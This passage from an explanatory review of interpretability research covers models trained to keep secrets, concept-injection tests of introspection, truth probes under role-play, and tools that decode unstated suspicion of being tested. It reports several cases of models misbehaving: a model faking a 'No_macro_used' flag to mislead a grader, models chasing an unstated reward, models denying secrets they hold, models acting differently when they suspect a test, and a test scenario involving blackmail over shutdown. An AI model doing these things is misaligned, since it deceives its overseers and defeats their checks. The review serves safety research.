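$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathbf{U}\,\mathrm{norm}(\mathbf{h}_\ell)\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_\ell$ is the activation vector, "norm" rescales it, and $\mathbf{U}$ is the table of weights the model uses to score every token in its vocabulary. While one model gave hints about "smile", the probability of "smile" peaked around layers 30 to 37, even though the model never wrote the word. Such peaks often came at short words like "a" and "the", which a noun could follow.

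To test this on all 20 models, the researchers averaged each token's probability at layer 32 over a whole reply and removed the tokens that the reply contained. The secret ranked first among the remaining tokens for 16.5% of replies and in the top five for 35%, so the "smile" example is clearer than most. For 15 of the models, the secret was in the top five for at least one of ten replies.

### Three kinds of secret

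In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) extended the method to other kinds of secret. They also checked that each model used the secret it was hiding, because a model that had learned only to refuse questions would have no secret to find.

| Model | Secret | Source of the secret | Check that the model uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret word (Gemma 2 9B) | "gold", "moon" or "flag" | Inferred from hints during training | When free to give hints about any word, it picks the secret one |
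| Encoded instruction (Llama 3.3 70B) | An instruction such as to reply in Polish | The prompt, in Base64, a standard way of encoding text | It obeys encoded instructions that were not in its training data |
| User's gender (Gemma 2 9B) | The user is female, or male in a second version | Inferred from replies during training | It answers two-option questions where the right answer depends on gender |

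On these checks, the trained models did far better than the original ones and about as well as an original model that had the secret in its prompt.

The gender model is the closest to an agent with a belief about an unobserved state. It gives a user advice suited to a woman, but when asked about the user's gender, it replies that it has no information. Taken literally, that reply implies a probability of about 0.5 that the user is female, while the advice fits a probability close to 1. Unlike a belief about a poker card, this belief does not depend on evidence, because the model learned to assume the same gender for every user.

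### What an auditor could find

The researchers then gave a smaller language model, the auditor, a single exchange with the secret-keeping model and asked it to guess the secret. In some trials, the auditor also received the output of a tool that reads activations, such as the logit lens or a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks activations into many features, most of them inactive at any moment, which researchers can label by meaning.

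When the exchange was an ordinary request, the tools raised the auditor's success rate in most settings. Readings from the original models, which had no trained secret, did not help and sometimes misled the auditor. The exception was the encoded instruction, because the original Llama can already decode some Base64. This control shows that the useful information came from the secret, not the wording of the request.

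Auditing is harder when the auditor asks about the secret directly, because the model usually refuses and the auditor learns nothing from the refusal. The tools still helped with the user's gender and the encoded instruction, but were largely ineffective for the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that the word is in the activations during only some refusals, because a model can refuse to name it without retrieving it. Overall, methods that relied only on the models' text did better than those that read activations.

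The result for refusals shows why a report gap is hard to measure at a single moment. A secret-word model's activations may contain no readable trace of the word while the model denies having one, even though the model then uses the word in its next hint. A denial may therefore be false even if a tool finds nothing during it. Researchers would do better to read the activations while the model is doing a task that requires the secret word.

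A positive reading can also mislead. A tool that compared the gender model's activations with the vectors for individual tokens sometimes returned words for both genders. These results showed that the subject of gender was active, but not which gender the model assumed.

The researchers also gave the auditor a lot of help. They told it what kind of secret to look for, gave it only two options for gender, and allowed it five guesses at the encoded instruction. In an earlier draft of the study, they trained the secret-word and gender models without any unrelated conversations. This left traces of the secret throughout the activations and made the tools unrealistically effective on the secret word. For the final version, they added ten unrelated examples for every example about the secret. How easily a tool finds a planted secret therefore depends partly on how researchers train the model.

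### Injecting a concept

Adding a vector to a model's activations gives researchers more control, because they choose when, where and how strongly to add it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026, first published online by Anthropic in 2025), Lindsey used this method to test whether Claude models can report on their own activations.

Lindsey made a vector for each of 50 random words. For a word $c$, the model read the request "Tell me about $c$", and Lindsey recorded the activations just before the reply, then subtracted the average for other words:

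$$\mathbf{v}_c = \mathbf{h}(c) - \overline{\mathbf{h}}$$

Lindsey then told the model that researchers can inject thoughts into its activations and would do so on some trials, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. On injection trials, Lindsey added a multiple of $\mathbf{v}_c$ at one layer, from just before the question until the end of the reply.

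A trial counted as a success only if the reply was coherent, reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. The order matters because a model that has already written "amphitheaters" for no reason could infer from its own text that something is wrong. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the model. It reported no injections in 100 trials without one, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.

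Most injections therefore failed. When they were weak, the model usually did not detect them. When they were too strong, it wrote about the concept as if it were real, or wrote nonsense. At strengths in between, it sometimes denied the injection while showing its effect. After an injection of "ocean", it wrote: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

Lindsey tested several simpler explanations:

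- *The vector makes the model say yes to anything.* The same injections did not increase "yes" answers to unrelated questions whose usual answer was no.
- *The model reports an injection as an excuse to mention the concept.* Lindsey told it to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, which gave it another way to mention the word. The detection rate was still 18%.
- *Any disturbance has the same effect.* Random vectors had to be much larger to produce any detections, and even then did so in only 9 of 100 trials.

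In one of two further experiments on what the models' reports depend on, Lindsey injected a word such as "bread" while each model read an unrelated sentence. All the models could often name the word they were "thinking about" and also repeat the sentence exactly, so the injection had not simply replaced what they read.

In the other experiment, Lindsey wrote a random one-word answer on the model's behalf and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Normally the model called the answer an accident. If Lindsey had injected the matching concept earlier in the conversation, the model more often said it had meant the answer and made up a reason for it. Injecting the concept after the answer had no such effect. The model's report about its intention therefore depended partly on its earlier activations, and Lindsey could make the report false by changing them.

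### Altered activations and altered prompts

In all of Lindsey's main trials, either the researchers had changed the activations or nothing unusual had happened. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that a model could therefore succeed by noticing that something is odd, without being able to tell that the oddity is in its activations. They added a condition in which they left the activations unchanged and made only the text odd. The prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a certain concept and that everything it wants to say relates to that concept.

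They tested this on open models because outsiders cannot alter Claude's activations. When the only possible answers were "injection" and "no injection", Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B behaved much like Claude. Both models gave few false alarms on normal trials and detected a fair share of injections, with Llama's detection rate well above Claude's. But both also answered "injection" on many of the trials with an odd prompt.

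That mistake is understandable because neither available answer described what had happened, so the researchers added a third answer for a manipulated prompt. Llama then performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen3 mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two answers and failed with three. Qwen2.5 72B almost never reported an intervention, so its results aren't evidence either way.

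Singh and colleagues conclude that success in the two-answer test does not establish introspection, but they do not claim that the models lack it. Their three-answer test also has a weakness. The sentence about the obsession is in the prompt, so a model could identify those trials by reading it, without examining its activations. The models failed to do so, which suggests that they were poor at explaining where an oddity came from, even when the prompt contained the evidence. A prompt about an obsession also changes the activations, possibly in much the same way as a concept vector does. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor the content of its internal states without knowing their source.

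They also re-examined tests in which a model learns from examples to predict a label that researchers computed from its activations. In one test, the label describes how strongly the model holds one of two conflicting beliefs. For example, the model has learned that the capital of France is Paris, but the prompt claims that it is Rome. Llama 3 70B predicted the label correctly 46% of the time for the belief it had learned and 54% for the claim in the prompt. A linear classifier that saw only the words "France" and "Rome", before the model had processed them, scored 50% and 55%. The model could therefore have based its answers on the words alone, just as a predictor that saw only the game record could estimate an opponent's strategy in the matrix games.

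### Finding the injected position

In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) made the question harder to answer by luck or by a general bias. They gave the model ten labelled tokens, added a concept vector at one of them or at none, and asked for the label of the altered token. The text was identical in every case. They took the answer from the model's first output token, so the model could not use anything it had already written. Guessing randomly among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time.

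| Model | Correct position after an injection | Correct "none" without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

These are averages over six sets of labels, and the results varied widely between sets. When the digits were in shuffled order, Llama reported an injection in 87% of trials that had none. The researchers used separate data to choose the layer, strength and 300 concepts that worked best, so the table shows what the models can do under favourable conditions.

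Two controls bear on the objection from Singh and colleagues. In the first, the researchers put the concept word itself into the text instead of injecting a vector, and the models rarely picked out its position. The second bears on Singh and colleagues' example of a trivial rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation vector is unusually long. When the researchers injected random vectors of the same size, accuracy fell below 10%, which rules out an explanation based on size alone. The first control does not settle whether these models would pass the three-answer test, because a single out-of-place word is a milder change than an instruction to be obsessed.

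The remaining disagreement is partly about definitions. Singh and colleagues apply the strong sense of introspection only to systems that represent facts about their own representations. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal anomaly is a form of introspection if the anomaly affects the report through the model's activations and the report does not just translate the injected vector directly into words. Neither definition settles whether a model could report an ordinary belief, which is not an anomaly.

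Zou and colleagues also studied how the model's report depends on attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. A group of 32 "gate" heads in the middle layers influenced whether the model reported an injection, and one or two "router" heads in a later layer helped select the position. When the researchers reset the gate heads to their values from a run without an injection, the model tended to answer "none", even if the router heads still supplied the position. A model can thus carry the correct answer in its activations but deny the injection, because a separate step influences whether it reports one.

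### Detection that does not reach the answer

Other experiments found the same pattern without resetting any components. *Latent Introspection* (2026) mainly tested a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The researchers injected concepts only while the model processed earlier text and stopped before it replied, so the injection could not directly affect the reply. The model denied that anything had happened, but the logit lens showed clear signs of detection in intermediate layers, which weakened in the final ones. *Latent Introspection* reports that sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9% when the prompt included accurate information about how such introspection might work, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%.

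The information had been available all along, so the original denials were a failure to report it. Training may contribute to this failure. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found moderate detection rates and no false alarms in unmodified open models. Removing the directions in the activations associated with refusing requests improved detection by about 50%. The ability appeared only after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, so this training seems both to create the ability and to limit it. The paper also cites related work by Rivera and Africa, who used light fine-tuning to raise detection to as much as 95.5%.

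Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, reached a more negative conclusion about eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. Ferrara altered the models' activations while they worked on ordinary benchmark questions, then asked them whether their computation had changed. The models could not tell altered runs from unaltered ones (AUC 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance). In the two models where Ferrara had calibrated the strength of the change, a linear probe detected it with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy.

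Ferrara also fine-tuned a model to report such changes. It classified all 200 test runs correctly, including changes in directions it had not seen in training, so the test can detect correct reports. One model without this fine-tuning, Qwen2.5 7B, always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but its confidence in that answer was lower when its activations had changed (AUC 0.647). A yes-or-no answer can therefore miss information that a graded answer would reveal.

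The results from Ferrara and from Zou and colleagues are less contradictory than they look, because the outcome probably depends on the type of change and the question asked. Zou and colleagues used concepts and settings selected for success and asked where the change was, while Ferrara used several types of change in unrelated tasks and asked whether anything had been changed. Model size cannot explain the difference, because the smallest model Zou and colleagues tested has only 4 billion parameters.

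Yes-or-no questions are especially unreliable in small models. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that injections also made such models more likely to answer "yes" when asked whether the Moon is made of green cheese. Claude Opus 4.1 had shown no such problem with the same control.

### Noticing without naming

A model may detect that a concept was injected without identifying the concept. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) injected 821 concepts into a Qwen and a Llama model over tens of thousands of trials. The models could often detect that something was wrong, but they frequently named the wrong concept.

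*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) found a similar split in models that process both images and text. Qwen3-VL 8B reported 61% of concept injections and 9% of random ones, and it reported none when nothing was injected. It named the right concept in only 3.3% of trials. When the researchers injected the concept without asking about thoughts, the model named it more often, 8.7% of the time.

Gemma 3 27B did much better. The researchers asked it to list separately what it had seen and what it had thought, and counted a success only if the injected concept appeared under thoughts and not under things seen. It succeeded for 33% of 100 concepts that had not been used to choose the settings. Under the same injection, it named the exact concept 31.3% of the time when asked about its thoughts, but only 3.3% of the time without that question. The question therefore helped bring out the word, rather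 than the injected vector simply pushing it into the output.

For decoded beliefs, identifying the content matters more than detecting a change, because a poker player who senses only that something has changed has learned nothing about the opponent's card. The injection experiments show that some models can sometimes access the content, but they provide much stronger evidence that models can notice a disturbance.

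### Playing someone with mistaken beliefs

A model playing Charles Darwin may assert that light travels through the aether, an invisible substance that physicists no longer believe exists. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether playing such a role also changes what the model represents as true.

They used a *truth probe*, a linear probe trained to separate true statements from false ones. Theirs learned from the activations at the last token of 800 true and 800 false statements. They rescaled its score $s(x)$ for each statement $x$ so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1:

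$$c(x) = \frac{s(x) - \bar{s}_{\text{false}}}{\bar{s}_{\text{true}} - \bar{s}_{\text{false}}}$$

The roles were ten historical figures and five general types of person from past eras. For each role, the researchers wrote 120 false statements that the person would have believed and 120 false statements on similar subjects that the person would have rejected. Since both sets are false, a difference between them should reflect the role.

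They induced the roles in four ways. The first three were describing the character in the prompt, giving the model up to 32 biographical questions and answers that didn't name the character, and fine-tuning it on 300 replies in character. The fourth, Open Character Training, trains the model to prefer replies that fit a written account of the character's outlook, then trains it on self-descriptions in the character's voice. For comparison, they studied emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in many other areas.

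The researchers measured the model's commitment to a false claim through its behaviour. They made it assert the claim and then told it that many experts disagree. They also asked it questions whose answers depended on the claim. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training | Shift of the probe score towards "true" | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
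| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The model trained on replies in character gave the character's identity in 98% of answers to questions about who it was. Yet its probe scores hardly changed, and it usually gave up the character's false beliefs when challenged, often while staying in character. Roles that came only from the prompt also changed what the model said much more than what the probe measured. That gap involves no secret, since the prompt openly assigns the role.

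Emergent misalignment produced the largest shift, and Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that it differs in kind from role-play. But the rows of the table use different statements. The first two concern beliefs of past eras. In the third, the probe shift covers only claims that deny or praise historical atrocities, while the other two figures also cover less extreme and neutral claims. Open Character Training made the model defend false claims slightly more often than emergent misalignment did, with less than half the shift in probe score, so a claim can guide a model's behaviour without the probe scoring it as true.

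### Truth or plausibility

Sturgeon and colleagues worry that their probe may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model believes it. They trained the probe on plain facts and falsehoods but applied it to errors that once convinced educated people, and such errors tend to sound plausible.

Their own figures give some grounds for the worry. After Llama was trained on replies in character, the probe gave an average score of 0.43 to false claims that the characters would have believed. Training had raised that average by only 0.05, so it must have been about 0.38 before the model took on any role, whereas an ordinary false statement scores 0. Either the original model was unsure about these claims, or the probe was responding partly to their plausibility. Measuring the change from the original score removes a constant effect of plausibility, but a role could also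 make a claim more expected in context without making the model treat it as true.

The researchers offer two replies. First, they trained a second probe to separate false claims that a character would have accepted from those the character would have rejected. Its direction was almost at right angles to the truth probe's, so the truth probe was not just measuring what the character would say. Second, the truth probe's scores predicted behaviour to some extent. The model defended about 7% of claims that scored one standard deviation below the mean and 27% of those one standard deviation above it. This link remained when they replaced each score with the change that training had caused in it, so plausibility is less likely to explain the whole link.

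### Planted and naturally formed content

Each of these designs gives researchers firm knowledge of something different, and leaves a different question for them to answer by inference.

| Design | What the researchers know | What they have to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained-in secret | The secret, and that the model can use it | Whether the secret is active when the model denies it |
| Injected concept | When, where and how strongly they changed the activations | Whether the model has access to the content or only notices a disturbance |
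| Adopted persona | The role, and which of its claims are false | Whether the probe measures belief |

None of these studies shows how a model would represent a secret that it formed without anyone intending it. Cywiński and colleagues note that the secrets they studied came from a single round of fine-tuning on examples, and that secrets arising in ordinary training, which has many stages, may be spread more widely through the activations. The logit lens scores single tokens, so it suits secrets that are one common word. A concealed aim, or a suspicion that the situation is a test, may not correspond to any single word.

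An injected concept such as "bread" also differs from a natural belief in that nothing in the text causes it and it serves no purpose in the task, which is probably why the model can notice it. A belief about an opponent's card follows from the bets and helps the model choose its move. A model that misses every injection might still report such a belief accurately, and being good at noticing injections might not help. Lindsey similarly warns that it is unclear how results from such an unnatural setting carry over to normal use.

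A tool's success rate on planted content is neither an upper nor a lower limit on its success rate on natural content. Tests on planted content are most useful for rejecting tools, because a tool that cannot find "gold" in a model trained to give hints about gold is unlikely to find something subtler. Passing shows only that a tool works when researchers already know the answer, and in a released model they would not know whether there was a secret to find.

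## Unspoken suspicion of being tested in released models

Before releasing a language model, a company may place it in an invented situation to see whether it misbehaves. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle is going to shut it down and is having an affair. The testers watch whether the model uses the affair to blackmail him. The model can't observe whether Kyle exists, so this is a hidden state, like an opponent's card in poker. Its evidence is how realistic the scenario looks.

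A model that recognises a test may behave differently with real users, so testers need to know what it infers. *Evaluation awareness* means that a model represents or states that it is being tested. Researchers can count the times a model writes in its reasoning that it may be in a test. To find a suspicion that the model never writes down, they can read its activations. A linear probe can detect a single fact that researchers have chosen and labelled in advance. Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders are newer tools that describe activations in words.

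### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) made one by fine-tuning a copy of the model they wanted to study. The oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question. At each placeholder, the researchers take a vector from the studied model, rescale it to the length of the oracle's own activation, and add it to that activation.

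The oracle learned from about a million examples. Some asked about instructions in the studied model's prompt, and others asked yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was positive. The rest asked the oracle to reproduce up to 20 tokens just before or after the recorded ones. The researchers knew every answer because they had the text. An auditor does not know the answer and has to rely on the oracle's skill carrying over to new questions. The skill carried over to some extent when the oracle was tested on the Taboo models, which keep a secret word. It named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that reads activations.

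When an auditor asks an oracle whether a model suspects it is being tested, the question suggests an answer, and the oracle may guess yes. A natural language autoencoder avoids this problem because nobody asks it a question.

### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method at Anthropic in May 2026. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. Here the compressed form is ordinary text. The method uses three copies of the same language model:

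1. The *target model* stays unchanged. It reads a text, and the researchers record its activation vector $\mathbf{h}$ at one token, usually from a layer about two thirds of the way through.
2. The *activation verbaliser* receives $\mathbf{h}$ in the place where the vector for a word would normally go. It then writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The *activation reconstructor*, which has only the layers up to the one that produced $\mathbf{h}$, reads the description and nothing else. It outputs a vector, $\mathrm{AR}(z)$.

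Training tries to make the reconstructed vector match the original. The reconstruction loss is the average squared distance between them:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{h} - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a closer match. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

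$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{h} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the fraction is 0.70. A perfect reconstruction would score 1. The study's autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The verbaliser is rewarded for any text that helps the reconstructor, whether or not the text is true or even readable, so the two could develop a private code. In some early runs, the text turned into gibberish while the reconstruction improved. To prevent this, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model would be attending to at the end of a text, and first trained both copies on the summaries it wrote. They then penalised the verbaliser for departing from that style. Paraphrasing the finished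 descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the useful information was in the ordinary meaning of the text.

The verbaliser is also much more powerful than the linear probes in the poker study, because it is an entire language model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that it could infer things the activation does not encode. They suggest this is less of a risk than with a direct question, because the verbaliser receives a single vector instead of the whole conversation.

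### Awareness in tests and in ordinary use

In one run of the blackmail test, Claude Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail Kyle and never mentioned a test in its reasoning. The verbaliser's description of the model's activations included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's replies in each transcript, excluding tool calls. The verbaliser described the activation at each token, and a language model graded each description for evaluation awareness. They counted a transcript as showing evaluation awareness if any of its 50 descriptions did. Another grader checked whether the model had stated its suspicion in the text. Two of the researchers labelled 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the first grader on 97% of them.

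The transcripts came from seven tests of alignment, which check for harmful or dishonest behaviour, and nine tests of capability. Decoded awareness exceeded 5% in 10 of the 16 tests, and in 7 of those 10 the model never stated any suspicion. Stated awareness exceeded 5% only in the blackmail test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives some of the individual figures. In a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while programming, such as deleting important files, decoded awareness was 16% and stated awareness was zero. Decoded awareness was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and below 1% in ordinary Claude.ai conversations from users who had agreed to share their data for training.

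The figure for ordinary use is better evidence of the grader's reliability than the 97% agreement. If the grader wrongly marked 3% of descriptions as showing awareness, and these errors were independent, it would flag 78% of transcripts, because each transcript has 50 descriptions and a single error is enough to flag it. To flag fewer than 1%, it must make this mistake in fewer than about one in 5,000 descriptions of ordinary conversations.

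The method flagged two of 50 transcripts (4%) from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. The researchers treated this as an approximate noise level, though with so small a sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. Both flagged transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations. The verbaliser correctly detected the topic of testing, but that does not mean the model thought it was being tested.

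Some of the positive results are ambiguous in the same way. One description that the researchers give as an example of awareness mentions "a complex GPQA-style question", one resembling the science questions in GPQA-Diamond. A model might recognise the style of a published question without concluding anything about who is asking it. The description of the blackmail scenario as constructed and manipulative is closer to an actual suspicion.

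The method can also miss awareness. In the blackmail test, decoded awareness was lower than stated awareness, even though a model that writes about being tested must have computed something about it. This is partly because the replies were thousands of tokens long. If 1% of a reply's tokens carried a readable sign of awareness, a random sample of 50 tokens would include at least one such token only about 40% of the time. The descriptions also often showed no awareness at tokens right beside the model's own statement, so sampling doesn't fully explain the gap.

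The percentages are therefore useful for comparing tests, but they do not measure how strongly the model suspected anything. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a figure of 20% does not mean the model assigns a 20% probability to being in a test. Nobody asked the model whether it thought it was being tested, so its silence was an omission rather than a false answer.

The researchers could have asked the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test, but they thought it could then reread the conversation and combine clues it had not combined while acting. They also thought it might not answer honestly.

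### Making a test more or less obvious

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the verbaliser by changing conditions that should raise or lower a model's suspicion and checking whether decoded awareness changed in the same direction. They used this indirect check because nobody can observe a model's true suspicion directly. One of their three manipulations was the comparison between tests and ordinary use.

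They also steered the model. They recorded its activations for a prompt that said it was being tested, subtracted those for a similar prompt that did not, and added or subtracted the resulting vector at every layer, scaled to a tenth of an activation's typical length. Adding the vector raised decoded awareness in all six tests they tried, and subtracting it lowered decoded awareness in all six. The six included two knowledge tests in which the model never stated any suspicion.

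The vector carries content about testing, so the verbaliser's output may partly reflect what the researchers had put in. In Anthropic's earlier audit of Opus 4.6, however, stronger steering away from the idea of a test steadily reduced both decoded and stated awareness in three alignment tests where awareness was measurable. The vector therefore changed the model's behaviour as well as the verbaliser's input.

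In the remaining manipulation, Claude rewrote the user's messages in eleven tests to make them more realistic. For example, one GPQA question asks which of four compounds fits a set of laboratory measurements. The new version drops the lettered options and comes from someone who has just made the compound and wants help identifying it. Decoded awareness was the same or lower in all eleven tests, although several differences were small enough to be due to chance.

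Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use, but object that it need not be a belief about being tested. A state that represented how artificial a prompt looks, or whether it is formatted like a benchmark, would respond to the manipulations in the same way. The objection is convincing for the GPQA example, where the rewriting removed the exam format along with the evidence of a test. Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing realistic prompts that openly announce a test with artificial-looking prompts from real users.

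### Reasoning about a grader

A model in training may also estimate how its work will be scored. During Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos Preview, researchers examined a training task that the model had to complete without macros (stored sequences of commands). The model used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True" at the top of its script. The verbaliser's descriptions referred to a grader and described the variable as a way to mislead it. The model's written output contained none of this reasoning. A reader can tell from the script that the variable's value is wrong, but has to rely on the descriptions for the motive.

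Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a simpler case in which they could intervene. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100. With no reward formula in the system prompt, the model always gave an odd number. When the prompt included a formula that gave a reward of 0.2 for even numbers and nothing for odd ones, the model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. According to the verbaliser's descriptions, it represented both the reward for even numbers and a suspicion that this was a test of its alignment.

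The researchers then used the autoencoder to steer the model:

1. They took the description of the activation at the end of the reward formula and changed mentions of reward to mentions of a penalty.
2. The reconstructor turned the original and the edited descriptions into vectors, and the researchers subtracted one from the other to get a difference $\Delta$. They averaged this over five descriptions of the same activation.
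3. They added the result to the model's activation $\mathbf{h}$ at that one token, with a strength $\alpha$:

$$\mathbf{h} \rightarrow \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\lVert\mathbf{h}\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

The model then gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than with a random vector. It always replied with a number, so the change had not just disrupted the model.

The edit did not mention odd numbers, so the model had to connect the penalty with the choice of an odd number. This makes the result more informative than a similar experiment with a poem, in which the researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in a description and the model changed its rhyme about half the time. In the poem experiment, the vector might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely.

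Šekrst and Geld agree that the result shows a causal link but interpret it more cautiously. The added vector may work like a new instruction that penalises even numbers, and the model would respond to it whether the original state was a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output. The experiment also did not examine the suspicion of being tested. The reward formula was in the prompt, so the model did not have to infer it, and the researchers changed only the part of the description about reward.

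The behaviour was fragile. The share of even numbers depended heavily on the size of the reward, and the researchers could not reproduce the effect through Anthropic's public interface. The result shows that a model can act on information about its reward without mentioning it, but it does not show how often this happens.

### Later Claude models

Anthropic publishes a system card with each major model, describing how the company tested it. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema, a writer on the forum LessWrong, examines the card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's activations reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge then scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings link awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made.

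| Model | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These figures are not comparable with the 16% and 26% for Opus 4.6. The investigator could examine a whole transcript with several tools, while the earlier study used 50 random tokens. The new measure is also stricter, because it counts awareness only when it is connected to something the model does. The table uses the same measure for every model, and Mythos 5.2 scores highest.

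According to cheema, the card does not report how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour or in which direction, which is what a reader would most want to know. Suppose the model refuses to do something harmful in a transcript that scores 8. The result is misleading if the model refused only because it suspected a test, but not if it would also have refused a real user. The percentage of high scores is the same in both cases. Under Anthropic's published principles, Claude may notice tests but should behave the same way regardless, so the size of the change would also show how well the model follows those principles.

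Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

### Invented details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions from natural language autoencoders often contained false claims about the text, and that further training did not make these less frequent. For example, given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser for Opus 4.6 named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true.

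Evaluation awareness has one of these two advantages, because it is more like a theme than a detail. But the study counted a transcript as showing awareness on the basis of a single description out of 50, so the suspicion did not have to recur. The very low rate in ordinary conversations shows that the verbaliser does not produce false reports of suspicion everywhere, but it could still produce them more readily when a text looks like an exam.

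Šekrst and Geld explain why training may do little to stop this. A description might link an activation with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and add that the model is deciding to soften bad news. Those words alone may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right vector. If so, the reconstruction would be just as good if the claim about softening bad news were false or missing. Similarly, a verbaliser might identify an activation by mentioning a benchmark, then add without penalty that the model suspects a test.

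In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested how far the reconstruction depends on the description being true, using a publicly released autoencoder for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B and 40 real conversations. For each conversation, the reconstructor converted the verbaliser's description and up to eight alternatives into vectors. The original description won a comparison if its vector was closer than the alternative's to the model's real activation.

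The original description won all 320 comparisons against descriptions of other conversations. It won only 60.2% of comparisons against copies of itself with one claim changed, for example from trademark law to copyright law. The 60.2% figure comes from 35 conversations and has a 95% confidence interval of 47% to 73%, so it may be no better than chance.

The reconstructor was more sensitive to light rewording than to a false claim. Rewording a description while leaving every claim intact increased the reconstruction's error, measured as the angle between the vectors, by 1.78 degrees. Changing a single claim increased it by 0.06 degrees. Replacing the description with one from another conversation increased it by about 24 degrees.

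The 60.2% measures how well the reconstruction score distinguishes a true description from a nearly identical false one, not the share of descriptions that are true. Since the verbaliser learns from that score, training puts little pressure on it to get individual details right.

The test may slightly underrate the method, because it assumes that the original description is correct. Verbalisers invent details, so both versions may have been false in some comparisons, which would pull the result towards 50%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that deleting true claims from a description damaged their own autoencoder's reconstruction more than deleting false ones, although the pattern was too noisy for checking individual claims.

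Denamganaï tested only claims that a reader could check against the conversation. The claim that a model suspects a test is about the model's processing, and the reconstructor might do better or worse on claims of that kind. The study also covers only one small model, so it does not establish how the autoencoders for Claude would perform.

### Blind spots and confidence

Activation oracles also have weaknesses. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that training an oracle on the model an auditor wants to examine can backfire. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3 8B to play Taboo. The table shows how often three kinds of oracle named the exact word for copies trained only on this game.

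| Model used to train the oracle | Secret word recovered |
|---|---|
| The original model, with no secret | 94% |
| A model with a different secret word | 71% |
| A model with the same secret word | 35% |

Linear probes could still find the word inside the oracle that failed to name it, so the oracle also represented something it didn't report. A likely reason is that traces of the word were present throughout the oracle's training but were never the answer to a question, so the oracle learned to ignore them. If a model represented the idea of a test in nearly all its training conversations, an oracle trained on that model might learn to ignore this too, though nobody in these studies tested that.

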